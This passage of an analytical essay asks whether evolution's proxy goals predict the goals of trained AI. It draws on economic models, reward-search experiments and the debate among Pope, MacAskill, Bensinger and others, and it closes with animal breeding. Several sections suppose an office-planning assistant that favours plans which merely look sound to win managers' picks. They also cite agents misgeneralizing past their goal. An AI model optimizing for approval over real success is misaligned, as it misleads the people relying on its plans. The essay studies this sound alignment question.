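The agent is undecided when its estimate δ equals −y. The condition requires accepting and rejecting to be equally good, on average, on those occasions. If accepting were better, agents with a slightly higher y would accept more often and succeed more often.

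A y of 0 is therefore best only if E(Δ | δ = 0) = 0, which means that the agent's errors cancel out when it thinks the two choices are equally good. An agent that makes errors could meet this condition only by coincidence, so the paper concludes that rewarding outcomes alone (y = 0) is optimal if, and "generically" only if, the agent processes its signals flawlessly.

### A numerical illustration

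In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the signal s_q is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. The expected advantage of accepting is then 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero when δ = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

To illustrate, suppose that p is 0.40 and the signal about rejecting happens to be 0.60. Accepting is the better choice, because 0.40 is more than 1/3, but an agent with y = 0 rejects. An agent with y = 1/3 compares 0.73 with 0.60 and accepts. The same liking can also cause a mistake. If p is 0.20 and the signal is 0.40, the agent accepts when it should have rejected. Samuelson and Swinkels give only the best value of y, but the average success rates follow from their setup:

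| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Also likes the act (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Likes the act so much that it always accepts (y = 1) | 50.0% |
| Cares only about success and knows that q is 1/3 | 55.6% |

The liking is a proxy goal. It helps, but less than knowing q would, and making it too strong removes the benefit.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust preferences much more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection favours those whose diet works out best, however complicated the effect of carrots on health. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would require trial and error over vastly more possibilities. Similarly, small mutations can strengthen the desire for sex, but they cannot easily produce an agent that knows that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to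 a successful birth. A better φ does not solve the problem either. In the example, some rules would make y = 0 best for one value of q but would fail where q is different.

### Why the best liking can look irrational

The best liking y for an act depends on the agent's error when it is close to undecided, because a small change in y alters only those decisions. It does not measure how valuable the act is on average, so a very valuable act needs no extra liking if the agent understands its benefits. In one example, the agent's estimates of both options are correct on average, but the best y is still negative.

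Suppose the expected advantage is a + bδ, with a and b positive. The best strength of liking, y, is then a/b. The smaller b is, the less informative the agent's estimate is about the true advantage, and the stronger the liking should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

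The best liking can also depend on whether the food is in view. In another example, distant food and food in view have the same average value, but the value of distant food varies more. The agent learns more by observing a value that varies widely, so its judgment deserves more weight when the food is distant. The best liking is 1/8 for distant food and 3/8 for food in view. An agent can have both if eating adds 1/8 to its happiness and looking at food without eating it lowers its happiness by 1/4. This agent would be happier with the cashews in the cupboard, even if it were certain it could resist them. The paper concludes that such inner conflict can be part of a good design and need not come from a mismatch between ancient desires and modern life.

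Samuelson and Swinkels explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills a person one time in 1,000 and otherwise gives no warning, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but people who survive eating it will probably learn to stop. People who believe the swamp is safe may keep crossing it until they die. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful than a similar fear of mushrooms.

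### Too few children to learn from

An agent might not need built-in likings if it could learn which choices lead to more children. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that this would not work well because each individual has so few children. Learning is much easier when results are frequent. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward and came within 5% of the best possible total.

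Robson and Robalino (2025) give a small example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more children, and chooses at random after a tie. The individual commits to the worse option one time in three.

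An individual with a built-in liking for A always chooses it and has 5/3 children on average, compared with 4/3 for someone who always chooses B. An individual who experiments has about 1.56, leaving aside the children from the trials. The type with the built-in liking therefore grows about 7% faster per generation than the type that experiments, and would double relative to it in about ten generations. Many ancestors had to live and die before selection could produce this liking, but their descendants can choose A without experimenting.

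Robson compares such likings to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. The program could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it had to judge positions partly by the pieces that remained. Although having a queen isn't the same as winning, the results of many complete games can show how much it helps.

Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) makes the argument more formal. In its model, individuals choose between options whose payoffs they don't know. If they have a utility function based on the expected rate of producing offspring, they can get the best result by following a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does equally well whatever the payoffs are must behave as if it contained that utility function.

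### What selection and the individual each contribute

An individual that likes food still has to find it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, the economist's model of an owner who depends on a better-informed manager. The principal is nature, meaning the long process of natural selection, and the agent is the individual. The principal's information, s, covers conditions that stay the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. The individual's information, t, covers local conditions, such as where the prey is today. Unlike an owner, nature in this model can choose what the agent wants but cannot pass s on to the agent.

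Rayo and Robson consider three other arrangements. If individuals knew both s and t, they could want only offspring and would choose correctly. If their utility could depend on every local detail, it could reward the right act in each situation, and they would never have to think. The third arrangement combines full knowledge with detailed utilities. Rayo and Robson reject all three as unrealistic for humans. For example, people are not born knowing that having an immune system compatible with their partner's affects their children's health, but partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to them.

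In the remaining arrangement, individuals know only t, and their utility depends on s but not directly on t. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, individuals will make the best choice given both kinds of information if their utility is

U = F + α(a, s).

Here F is the quality-adjusted number of offspring, a is the action, and α is an additional liking for the action that reflects ancestral experience. They also show that wanting only offspring is generally not optimal.

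In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount of fat an individual chooses and the ideal amount. Suppose ancestral experience points to 10 units and the individual's own observations point to 16. If the two are equally reliable, the best choice is 13. An individual who wanted only offspring would choose 16, because the ancestral figure is unavailable to them. Adding the term −(a − 10)² to their utility, where a is the amount chosen, makes them choose 13. If ancestral experience were four times as precise, the best choice would be 11.2, and the added term would need four times the weight.

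Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in Arctic Canada, where hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers. Each encounter with a bear is more dangerous than a river crossing, but hikers cross so many rivers that the total danger from rivers is greater. A strong built-in fear of bears works well because there are few good reasons to approach one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, though, and judging the current from the bank works better than relying on an inherited fear.

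The added liking achieves everything that sharing the information would have achieved under Rayo and Robson's conditions, but only part of it in Samuelson and Swinkels's example. In both models the agent still wants the outcome that selection favours, because success keeps its utility of 1 and F remains in U. The models therefore better explain why people would want both food and descendants than why someone would not care about descendants at all. Rayo and Robson add that utility could also be divided in other ways, because the number of offspring depends on the action.

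The models show that proxy goals would have been useful, but not that human desires arose for this reason. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the human arrangement may be a historical accident. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out useful ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theories, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

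### Searching for the best reward

The computer scientists and psychologists Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea in simulations. They kept the standard for judging an agent, its fitness, separate from the reward it learned from. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)].

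Here r is a reward function, h is the full history of an agent that learns from r in some environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average covers all the environments the agent might live in. The formula involves two searches. Each agent searches during its lifetime for behaviour that earns reward. An outer search, playing the part of evolution, compares reward functions by the fitness they lead to.

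One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which translates the fitness standard directly into reward. If fitness is the number of children, for example, it could give one unit of reward for each birth. Because the fitness-based reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than it on average. The experiments tested whether the optimal reward did better.

The first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers, with boxes in two of the four corners. The agent could walk, open a box and eat. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. Each meal added one unit of fitness. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners varied between agents, so each agent had to learn where the boxes were.

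Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the food boxes were empty for the first half. In both conditions, agents got more food with the best reward function than with the best fitness-based one, on average over 200 sampled environments.

When food was always available, the best reward function gave the agent 0.3 or 0.7 after a meal, and 0.1 or 0.2 when it was hungry and had just opened a box. When food came late, the best function penalized hunger by 0.05, but by only 0.01 when the agent had just opened a box. Agents with this reward opened boxes that were still empty, so they were ready when the food appeared. They ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. Agents with some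 other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often, but spent too little time eating.

The second experiment used a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only from the same square. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves with a model of the world learned from experience. But this model based its predictions only on the agent's current observation, so it wrongly predicted food in places where the agent had eaten before.

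Singh and colleagues considered rewards that combined eating with novelty. The novelty part was larger the longer it had been since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Agents lived for 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 200 environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
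| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal was to eat worms got stuck and did much worse than one that moved at random. The best agent had the same faulty model, but it also had the goal of seeking novelty, which kept it exploring the corridors. Eating still needed some weight, or the agent would have had no reason to eat a worm when it found one.

An earlier experiment found that penalizing thirst in an agent's reward function could increase its fitness, even though drinking itself added nothing to fitness. In Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, agents gained fitness by eating but could not eat while thirsty. The experiment compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. With some larger penalties, agents spent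 less time thirsty but also ate fewer meals.

### How far the result reaches

These results depend on what the agents could learn and how long they lived. Singh and colleagues say that, in the box experiment, rewarding food alone could eventually lead to the best behaviour if an agent had enough time in an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method. In the worm experiment, more time would not have been enough, because the agent's model could not represent where the next worm might be.

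This also distinguishes these proxies from what computer scientists call shaping rewards, which temporarily speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged. In the worm experiment, the policy that looked best to the agent under the fitness-based reward was bad. The desire for novelty helped because it permanently changed what the agent did.

A standard textbook by Andrew Barto, one of the paper's authors, and Richard Sutton advises developers to use reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who design rewards by hand, because agents often learn to reach a rewarded subgoal without reaching the final goal. They found their own rewards through an extensive search that scored every candidate by fitness, and they chose them for particular kinds of environment. If the food lay in the open, an agent that liked opening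 boxes would waste time on them.

### Whether a language model needs a proxy

None of these models describes a generator trained on human choices, so applying them to the office assistant is an extrapolation. They give reasons to expect a proxy goal when an agent cannot represent the selector's goal, as with a squirrel, or cannot tell which acts serve it, as with the forager in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. A language model planning an office move often has neither problem. It has learned about leases, lifts and tired staff from text, so it can represent the aim of moving forty people into a new building on time and can estimate which plans would achieve it. A separate liking for gradual moves would then add little, just as y = 0 is best for an agent that reads its signals correctly.

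Where the assistant's estimates are poor, a proxy could still help. Suppose it overrates weekend moves because much of what it learned about them came from removal firms' advertisements. If managers keep picking gradual plans, training could correct the estimate or create a general liking for gradual plans. Selection in Samuelson and Swinkels's model can make only the second kind of change, but gradient descent can make either. Both would improve its plans for office moves, but the general liking could do harm if the assistant had to plan a hospital evacuation.

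People can also give the assistant information it lacks, which nature cannot do for the individual in Rayo and Robson's model. An administrator who learned that the lifts stop during a fire alarm could say so in the request. An assistant that aimed at a safe evacuation would then change its plan, without needing a built-in dislike of lifts.

So one reason to expect proxy goals is weaker for language models than for squirrels or early humans. But a language model that can represent human aims may still not adopt them. A proxy with no advantage over the intended aim can survive training if it leads to the same outputs, as following the reward notes did in Jia and Wu's experiments.

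Better understanding also does not determine which human aim the assistant would serve. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent without a proxy wants exactly what selection favours. For the office assistant, selection favours having its plan picked by a manager, not making the move succeed, so an assistant without a proxy could still recommend a plan that only looks sound.

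## Where training differs from natural selection

A language model that already understands office moves needs a proxy goal less than a squirrel does. Training also differs from natural selection in what it changes, how much feedback it supplies and whether anyone monitors the result. Critics of the evolutionary argument think these differences leave it with almost no force, while its defenders think the important part still holds.

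### Building a learner or editing one

Gradient descent changes the network that writes the plans, whereas natural selection changes only the genes that build a learning brain. When a manager rejects a weekend move, training weakens whatever in the assistant led to that plan. A forager who dies childless leaves fewer copies of their genes in the next generation, but this outcome changes nothing in the forager's own brain.

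Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this makes evolution a poor guide to AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in an AI system's abilities that its training in good behaviour fails to keep up with.) He thinks the way people acquire values during their own lives is a much better guide, though he adds that being more informative than evolution is a low bar. Selection acted on people's reward circuits and ways of learning, and only through them on what people want. Anyone who knew a person's circuits and experiences could therefore predict that person's values equally well without knowing why the circuits evolved:

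P(values | circuits, experiences, evolutionary history) = P(values | circuits, experiences).

In an earlier essay, he gave several reasons for relying more on human learning than on evolution. Human learning and AI training both adjust a very large number of connections, whereas a genome is small. Billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains and surroundings, but the human species evolved only once. Researchers can also observe human learning today and experiment on it, while nobody knows exactly which pressures acted on early humans. He estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how goals relate to training should come from human learning and about 4% from evolution, with the rest from fields such as economics and machine learning. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

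Human learning suggests a fairly direct link between what people find rewarding and what they come to want. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a world without dogs, even if they become very powerful. But people don't simply want their reward circuits to be active. If a button gave them constant pleasure and killed a member of their family, most would not press it. By this comparison, the office assistant would come to value things that regularly earned picks, such as schedules that keep every team working, rather than the picks themselves. That is more hopeful than the argument from evolution, but long equipment lists and tidy layouts may also have earned picks regularly, so the assistant could come to value those too.

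Pope also denies that modern humans are a trained system meeting a new situation. A child who loves ice cream has eaten it, so the child's brain learned in the modern world. In his terms, early humans and modern humans come from separate training runs on different data. The evolutionary case would then be like training one assistant on office moves and a fresh one on hospital evacuations, and finding that they behave differently.

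Pope is right about learned wants, but the reward circuits did move from one environment to another. Natural selection shaped the human response to sweetness in a world of ripe fruit, and the same response then guided children's learning in a world of ice cream. Something similar can happen in training with a separate reward model. The developers fit the reward model to human choices about office moves, and if they then use it to train the assistant on hospital evacuations, it may reward the wrong plans. Here the comparison with evolution is closer than Pope allows, although developers can refit a faulty reward model once someone notices the fault.

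### A goal that genes could not specify

Another argument, from 2026, is that natural selection never had a real chance of making people want inclusive fitness. A genome would have to make every adult want something highly abstract, whatever their upbringing and surroundings. The corresponding task for developers, which nobody attempts, would be to fix an assistant's goals by choosing only the network's layout and training settings, before it had processed any data. Some arrangement of a brain's connections would make a person want inclusive fitness, and gradient descent adjusts connections, so selection's failure is weak evidence that training will fail.

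Early humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness. If nobody ever thinks of a goal, rewards cannot strengthen the thought of it, and selection cannot favour people who want it. Hubinger and colleagues made the related point in 2019 that nothing early humans saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA exists, so a desire for fitness would have required a built-in model of genetics. A desire for food needs much less built-in knowledge, because people can see and taste food.

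The claim that no genome could encode a desire for fitness may be too strong. Genes plausibly encode something about snakes, and a rough desire for many descendants would be far simpler than the biologist's definition of fitness. Still, the argument attributes the best-known failure of goal transfer to the genome's inability to represent the goal. Language models can represent what people want, so they mostly avoid this one obstacle to inheriting human goals.

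### The mathematical link between the two processes

Defenders of the comparison reply that selection and gradient descent are closely related mathematically. Suppose that each variant of a system has weights θ + ε, where ε is a small random mutation with variance σ² in every direction, and that each variant leaves copies in proportion to its score F. From one generation to the next, the average weights then change by approximately

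σ² ∇F(θ) / F(θ).

Here ∇F is the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. Suppose a system has a single weight and a score of 10, and the score rises by 2 for each unit the weight increases. Mutation raises the weight by 0.1 in half the variants and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, so they score 10.2 and 9.8. The variants with the higher weight make up 51% of the next generation, and the average weight rises by 0.002. Gradient descent, adapted to raise a score, would also increase the weight slightly.

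One critic answered that training and natural selection have little in common beyond local search and some randomness. This understates the likeness, because in the simplified model of evolution the average step follows the slope of fitness. But the formula applies to whatever varies, which in nature is genes, so natural selection still differs from training in changing how a brain starts out rather than what it has learned.

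Natural selection and training also differ in which solutions they can easily reach. A mutation can change an animal's behaviour by altering how a protein folds, however complex the chemistry involved. A network has to compute each output through a limited number of layers, and it learns shortcuts that its data contain. So even if training does produce proxy goals, the odd tastes of humans may be a poor guide to what those goals are.

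### Feedback on a lifetime and on a word

Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates between one step of selection and the next, conservatively assuming two updates per second and a 20-year generation. Selection then slightly changes the balance of genes, and death erases everything people learned except what they passed on through culture. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

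Developers have tried placing one learning process inside another, but with a far smaller imbalance than this. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner process. Pope concludes that a developer would have to leave an inner learner unsupervised for about a billion steps to reproduce what happened in evolution.

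The following assumptions allow a rough estimate of feedback in bits. Suppose a forager makes one decision a minute for 16 hours a day over 40 years and ends up with between 0 and 7 surviving children, an outcome that conveys at most 3 bits. Suppose a manager picks one of four plans of 500 tokens each. In general training on text, the network predicts every next token. Suppose each correct token supplies 2 bits, as an event with a probability of one in four does.

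| Process | What receives a score | Bits per score | Actions per score | Bits per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A lifetime | 3 | 14 million decisions | 0.0000002 |
| Managers' picks | A set of four plans | 2 | 2,000 tokens | 0.001 |
| Text prediction | One token | 2 | 1 token | 2 |

On these assumptions, picks supply about 5,000 times as much feedback per action as selection does, and text prediction supplies 2,000 times as much as picks. A decision and a token are not really the same unit, and other assumptions could change the figures tenfold or more, but the ranking would stay the same. The common claim that AI training corrects every output is therefore true mainly of text prediction. A pick is feedback on a whole plan at once, somewhat as reproduction is feedback on a whole life.

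In total, selection may have had more feedback than the office assistant gets from its managers. If 10,000 people in each of 10,000 generations supplied 3 bits each, selection received 300 million bits, compared with the 20,000 bits the assistant gets from ten thousand picks. Selection must have used only a small part of this, because chance affects who has children. But the dense feedback in AI training comes largely from text that people wrote for other purposes, so we can't conclude from it alone that the assistant inherited the managers' aims.

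Some participants in the debate compare calendar time instead. One estimated that inclusive fitness has a horizon of about 50 years and that a large training run lasts about five months, a roughly hundredfold difference, and added that AI systems read and write much faster than people. Another replied that selection usually needs thousands of years to produce noticeable traits in mammals, which makes the difference at least ten-thousandfold. Neither figure measures how often the learner receives a correction relevant to its goal.

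Correcting the assistant more often should improve its plans for requests like those in the record. But when every correction fits several goals equally well, as with Jia and Wu's reward notes, more frequent correction does not determine which of those goals it learns.

Training has a further advantage over selection because developers can correct the steps a model took to reach an answer, if it writes them down. An animal's thoughts leave no such record for selection to act on. Some readers of Pope's essay think long written reasoning makes AI training more like evolution again, since the model does a lot of work before it is scored. Others reply that the model, unlike a newborn, keeps what it has learned about people from one problem to the next.

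The standard is also usually steadier in training. Natural selection favours whichever traits help at the time, as when soot shifted the advantage from pale moths to dark ones. A developer who trains a network to label pictures rewards correct labels throughout, which should make the network more likely to simply do the task. Managers disagree and change their minds, so their choices are less consistent than picture labels, but they generally all want an office move that works.

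### What developers can foresee

The philosopher Will MacAskill considers lack of intention the most basic difference. In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he points out that nothing in evolution was trying to produce beings that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He lists four things they can do that evolution could not:

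- They can observe a system in many different situations, including some that they choose in order to provoke failures.
- They can shape an individual system in detail throughout training, instead of choosing among random genomes.
- They can look inside the network with interpretability tools, which reveal at least part of how it works.
- They can train a system away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

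MacAskill still accepts the comparison as a way to explain to a layperson that training may not produce the intended behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He rejects it as a guide to how hard the problem is.

His list is relevant to underdetermination because the company could ask its assistant for hospital plans before any hospital did, and could include facts about the lifts that make the most impressive plan dangerous. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agrees with MacAskill about the basic difference and attributes much of their disagreement to how incompetent each expects people to be. The tools make transfer more likely only if developers use them on the cases that matter.

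Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the book. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution supports the claim that a single training run shapes preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. A single run here means gradient descent on a set of training data, without people examining the results and making adjustments. The book's stronger conclusion also requires that the resulting faults be hard to see and hard to patch.

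Gillen wrote that MacAskill's four tools could count against that further premise, because testing and interpretability might reveal faults, while detailed shaping and training away from power-seeking might fix them. But he thought the book's examples of strange behaviour in language models were enough to show that current techniques neither reveal nor fix faults well.

One reader asked which of MacAskill's tools could not be part of a single training process. Gillen named detailed shaping and interpretability, because both involve human intervention. The reader replied that the book was much less precise than this. If its argument was about such a narrow kind of training, the reader added, the book needed to explain how that related to actual practice, in which developers examine intermediate results and make changes. Gillen accepted another reader's point that neither side was offering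 a proof, so a critic could fairly summarize the main argument and leave out supporting points that the critic thought failed.

Gillen's distinction is useful whether or not the book draws it. Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, so nothing in a single run on ten thousand picks prepares the assistant for hospitals. The foresight comes from people who choose the data, run tests and decide whether to train again. Evolution's lack of foresight therefore isn't enough reason to dismiss its lesson about a single run, but MacAskill is right that the lesson doesn't carry over directly to a company that keeps checking and retraining.

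Some changes of situation are also hard to test. A defender of the comparison expected AI systems to gain, as humans did, far more ways to alter their surroundings. A ruler who distrusts a general can give him one battalion at a time, but the general's good conduct with one battalion may not show what he would do with the whole army, and he would probably recognize a fake offer of the whole army. This is a serious problem for testing systems that might gain great power, but it matters much less for the office assistant, because the company can hold an evacuation drill.

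### The argument without evolution

Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He says the comparison with evolution is meant to illustrate that, by default, the link between a training target and the final objective of a much smarter system is complicated and depends on circumstances. He denies that it means people will fail because evolution did.

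He then states the argument in three steps that don't mention evolution. Training a system for success tends to produce many internal drives whose balance leads to success in training. Current AI systems show many signs of such conflicting drives. When companies try to fix the resulting behaviour, the drives seem to remain, as when a model behaves well in one language but not after the user switches to Portuguese.

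MacAskill replied that none of Bensinger's responses supports the claim that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely. The Portuguese example also has a simpler explanation than hidden drives, which is that good behaviour learned in one language may not carry over to another. Researchers can investigate this failure of transfer by training models in different ways and comparing the results, which they cannot do for a claim about early humans.

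### Research as evolution, training as a lifetime

Some defenders of the argument accept that a training run resembles the learning a human brain does during life, guided by its reward circuits. They compare evolution instead to the whole field of machine-learning research, in which researchers try out network designs and reward functions and keep the ones that work.

This version contains two possible gaps. People's values differ from whatever would maximize their future reward, and also from whatever would maximize inclusive fitness. An AI system's goals could likewise differ from what scores best in training and from what its developers intended. One opponent accepted this structure but expected the gap between the system and its developers to be far smaller than the gap between humans and fitness. Developers can choose the training data and the reward for each action, and a reward function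 learned from large amounts of data can include much of what people value. Evolution could only produce simple reward circuits, and people then learned from whatever they encountered.

Steven Byrnes answers the objection about foresight with a story. An intelligent designer called Ev creates humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives. Pain makes them avoid injury, and a detector on the tongue makes them want sweet food when they are hungry. Ev tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design until they do well, and then leaves them alone.

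Much of what the humans' descendants care about today surprises Ev. Some avoid walking under ladders, or care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo. Others take drugs to change the hunger or attention that she designed. People satisfy her drive to explore by playing video games indoors, and her drive for sweet food by drinking cola. In Byrnes's analogy, Ev stands for AI programmers, human learning for AI training, and adult humans for trained AI systems. He expects some of these systems will eventually act and invent technologies without detailed human approval, as Ev's humans did without hers.

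The story shows that intending an outcome and testing for it are not enough if the tests cover only the original environment. But Ev never checks on her humans again, and MacAskill's list is mostly things developers could do during those 100,000 years. Her surprise is also invented, and Byrnes concedes that people can say in hindsight that she should have foreseen these outcomes. He limits his prediction to the kinds of AI system he personally expects, so the story does not establish that language models trained on human choices will behave like Ev's humans.

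Ev is like a company that trains a reward model on people's choices among plans for office moves, checks the office assistant's plans for other office moves, and then sells the assistant to hospitals without checking any more plans. The more often the company checks the hospital plans against something other than how they read, the less the story applies.

### Ordinary facts that the comparison predicts

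One defender argued that the evolutionary comparison deserves some weight because it fits many basic facts about neural networks:

| Living things | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| A species adapts to one niche and has low fitness outside it | A network fits its training data too closely and does badly on other data |
| A species in a new environment often loses structures it used in the old one | A network trained on a second task often loses what it learned for the first |
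| Some chemical can poison or sterilize most organisms | Some specially altered input can usually fool a network |
| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to normal ones when there are no antibiotics | Networks trained to resist such inputs generally perform worse overall |

A critic replied that people had matched these facts to evolution after discovering them. The brain inspired network designs for recognizing images and a method by which game-playing systems learn again from stored experiences, but the critic knew of no comparable advance that came from thinking about evolution. The defender answered that evolution might predict general facts well without suggesting particular designs.

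The critic and the defender also disagreed about the size of learning steps. Evolution and training both work best with steps that are neither too large nor too small. But developers usually make a network's steps smaller as training goes on, and the critic saw no counterpart to this in evolution. The defender suggested that the counterpart is the generally lower mutation rate per unit of DNA in complex organisms, and that someone clever might have predicted the smaller steps from this.

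Even if the defender is right about all of these facts, most of them concern how well a system performs, not what it aims at. The fact in the first row is the most relevant to goals, because it gives reason to expect trouble outside the training distribution. But a species that dies out in a new climate has failed in capability, whereas the CoinRun agents kept their skill and used it to run past the coin.

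### The version that survives

The comparison is strongest when natural selection stands for the people and methods that set up the training, and a human lifetime stands for the training run. It then supports the prediction that a learner tends to want particular things its rewards reinforced, and that these wants can lead it away from what the designers intended in situations the rewards did not cover. The goals need not be strange or unforeseeable, and the prediction is weaker where people test the new situations and correct what they find.

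The argument from evolution also gives no probability. The 2026 argument about genomes includes a comparison to forecasting a war's casualties. Someone who knows nothing about the war might start from the average of past wars, but almost any direct information about the countries involved should outweigh that average. By the same reasoning, evolution may have been a sensible part of a best guess about AI in 2005, when there was little other evidence. A company that wants to know what its assistant will propose for a hospital can now learn more from experiments on trained models than from the history of human diets.

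## What selective breeding shows

Animal breeding offers another kind of evidence because breeders, unlike natural selection, have a goal and can change how they select if the results disappoint them. In this respect they resemble a manager who picks plans. Breeders also keep records, so we can compare what they selected for with what they got.

### Breeding people for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used breeding to answer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI. He considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He imagines breeding humans for friendliness and for corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction. He thinks these humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of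 the friendly people always ran the programme, and did so carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano gives little argument for this claim, and its two parts depend on different things. Within the present range, friendly people already exist, so breeders would only have to make them more common. Beyond it, the breeders would have to keep up with the people they were judging. They would come from the programme themselves, so they would be about as clever as those people and might detect false friendliness that we would miss. Similarly, Christiano is most optimistic about AI training in which the reward function becomes smarter in parallel with the system.

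The same arrangement could also pass on an error. If the first breeders mistook charm for friendliness, the charming people they favoured would choose the next generation. One reader who agreed with most of Christiano's list was still "pretty uncertain" about this thought experiment. Nobody has data on such a programme, so the evidence has to come from breeding theory and other animals.

### Predicting the next generation

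Breeders predict the effect of selection with a short equation:

R = h²S.

R is the response, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

Suppose a breeder scores dogs for calmness around strangers. The average is 50 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is 10. The breeder breeds only the calmest fifth, which average 64, so S is 14. If h² is 0.36, R is about 5, and the puppies will average about 55.

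At that rate, ten generations would raise the average by 50 points, to a score that only about one in 3.5 million of the original dogs would have reached. Gains usually slow as useful variation runs out. Still, breeding can produce animals beyond the original range, because it gathers gene variants scattered among many animals into one.

Selection for one trait can also change another that nobody selected for. The expected change is

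CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y.

CR is the correlated response, the change in the unselected trait Y when breeders select for trait X. The selection intensity, i, is S divided by the standard deviation of X, so here it is 1.4. h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation, r_G, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the same inherited differences affect both traits.

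If X is calmness and Y is playfulness, with h_X = 0.6, h_Y = 0.5, r_G = 0.5 and σ_Y = 10, then

CR = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.1.

The puppies will be 2.1 points more playful, although the breeder never looked at playfulness. If the genetic correlation were −0.5, they would be 2.1 points less playful, and if it were 0, only chance would change the average.

Neither equation has a term for what the breeder wants. A breeder may want dogs that are safe with children but select for calmness because it is easy to score. Safety is then the unselected trait, Y, and improves only as far as it shares its genetic basis with calmness. With the same numbers, safety would rise by 2.1 points per generation, compared with 3.5 if the breeder could select for it directly. A manager who wants plans that work but can judge only how they read has a similar problem. However, nobody has measured anything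 like r_G for the office assistant, and training changes shared weights, not gene frequencies.

### The tame foxes

The best-known experiment on breeding for temperament began in Russia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). He bred from those that showed less fear when someone put a hand into the cage. According to the usual account, ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into animals that craved human attention.

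The foxes also became famous for changes that nobody had selected for, such as floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. *The domestication of the larynx* says that such changes appeared within six generations, and that selecting rats for tameness also produced unselected changes. Many biologists took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that selection for tameness produces. In terms of the equation, these traits would all have a substantial genetic correlation with tameness.

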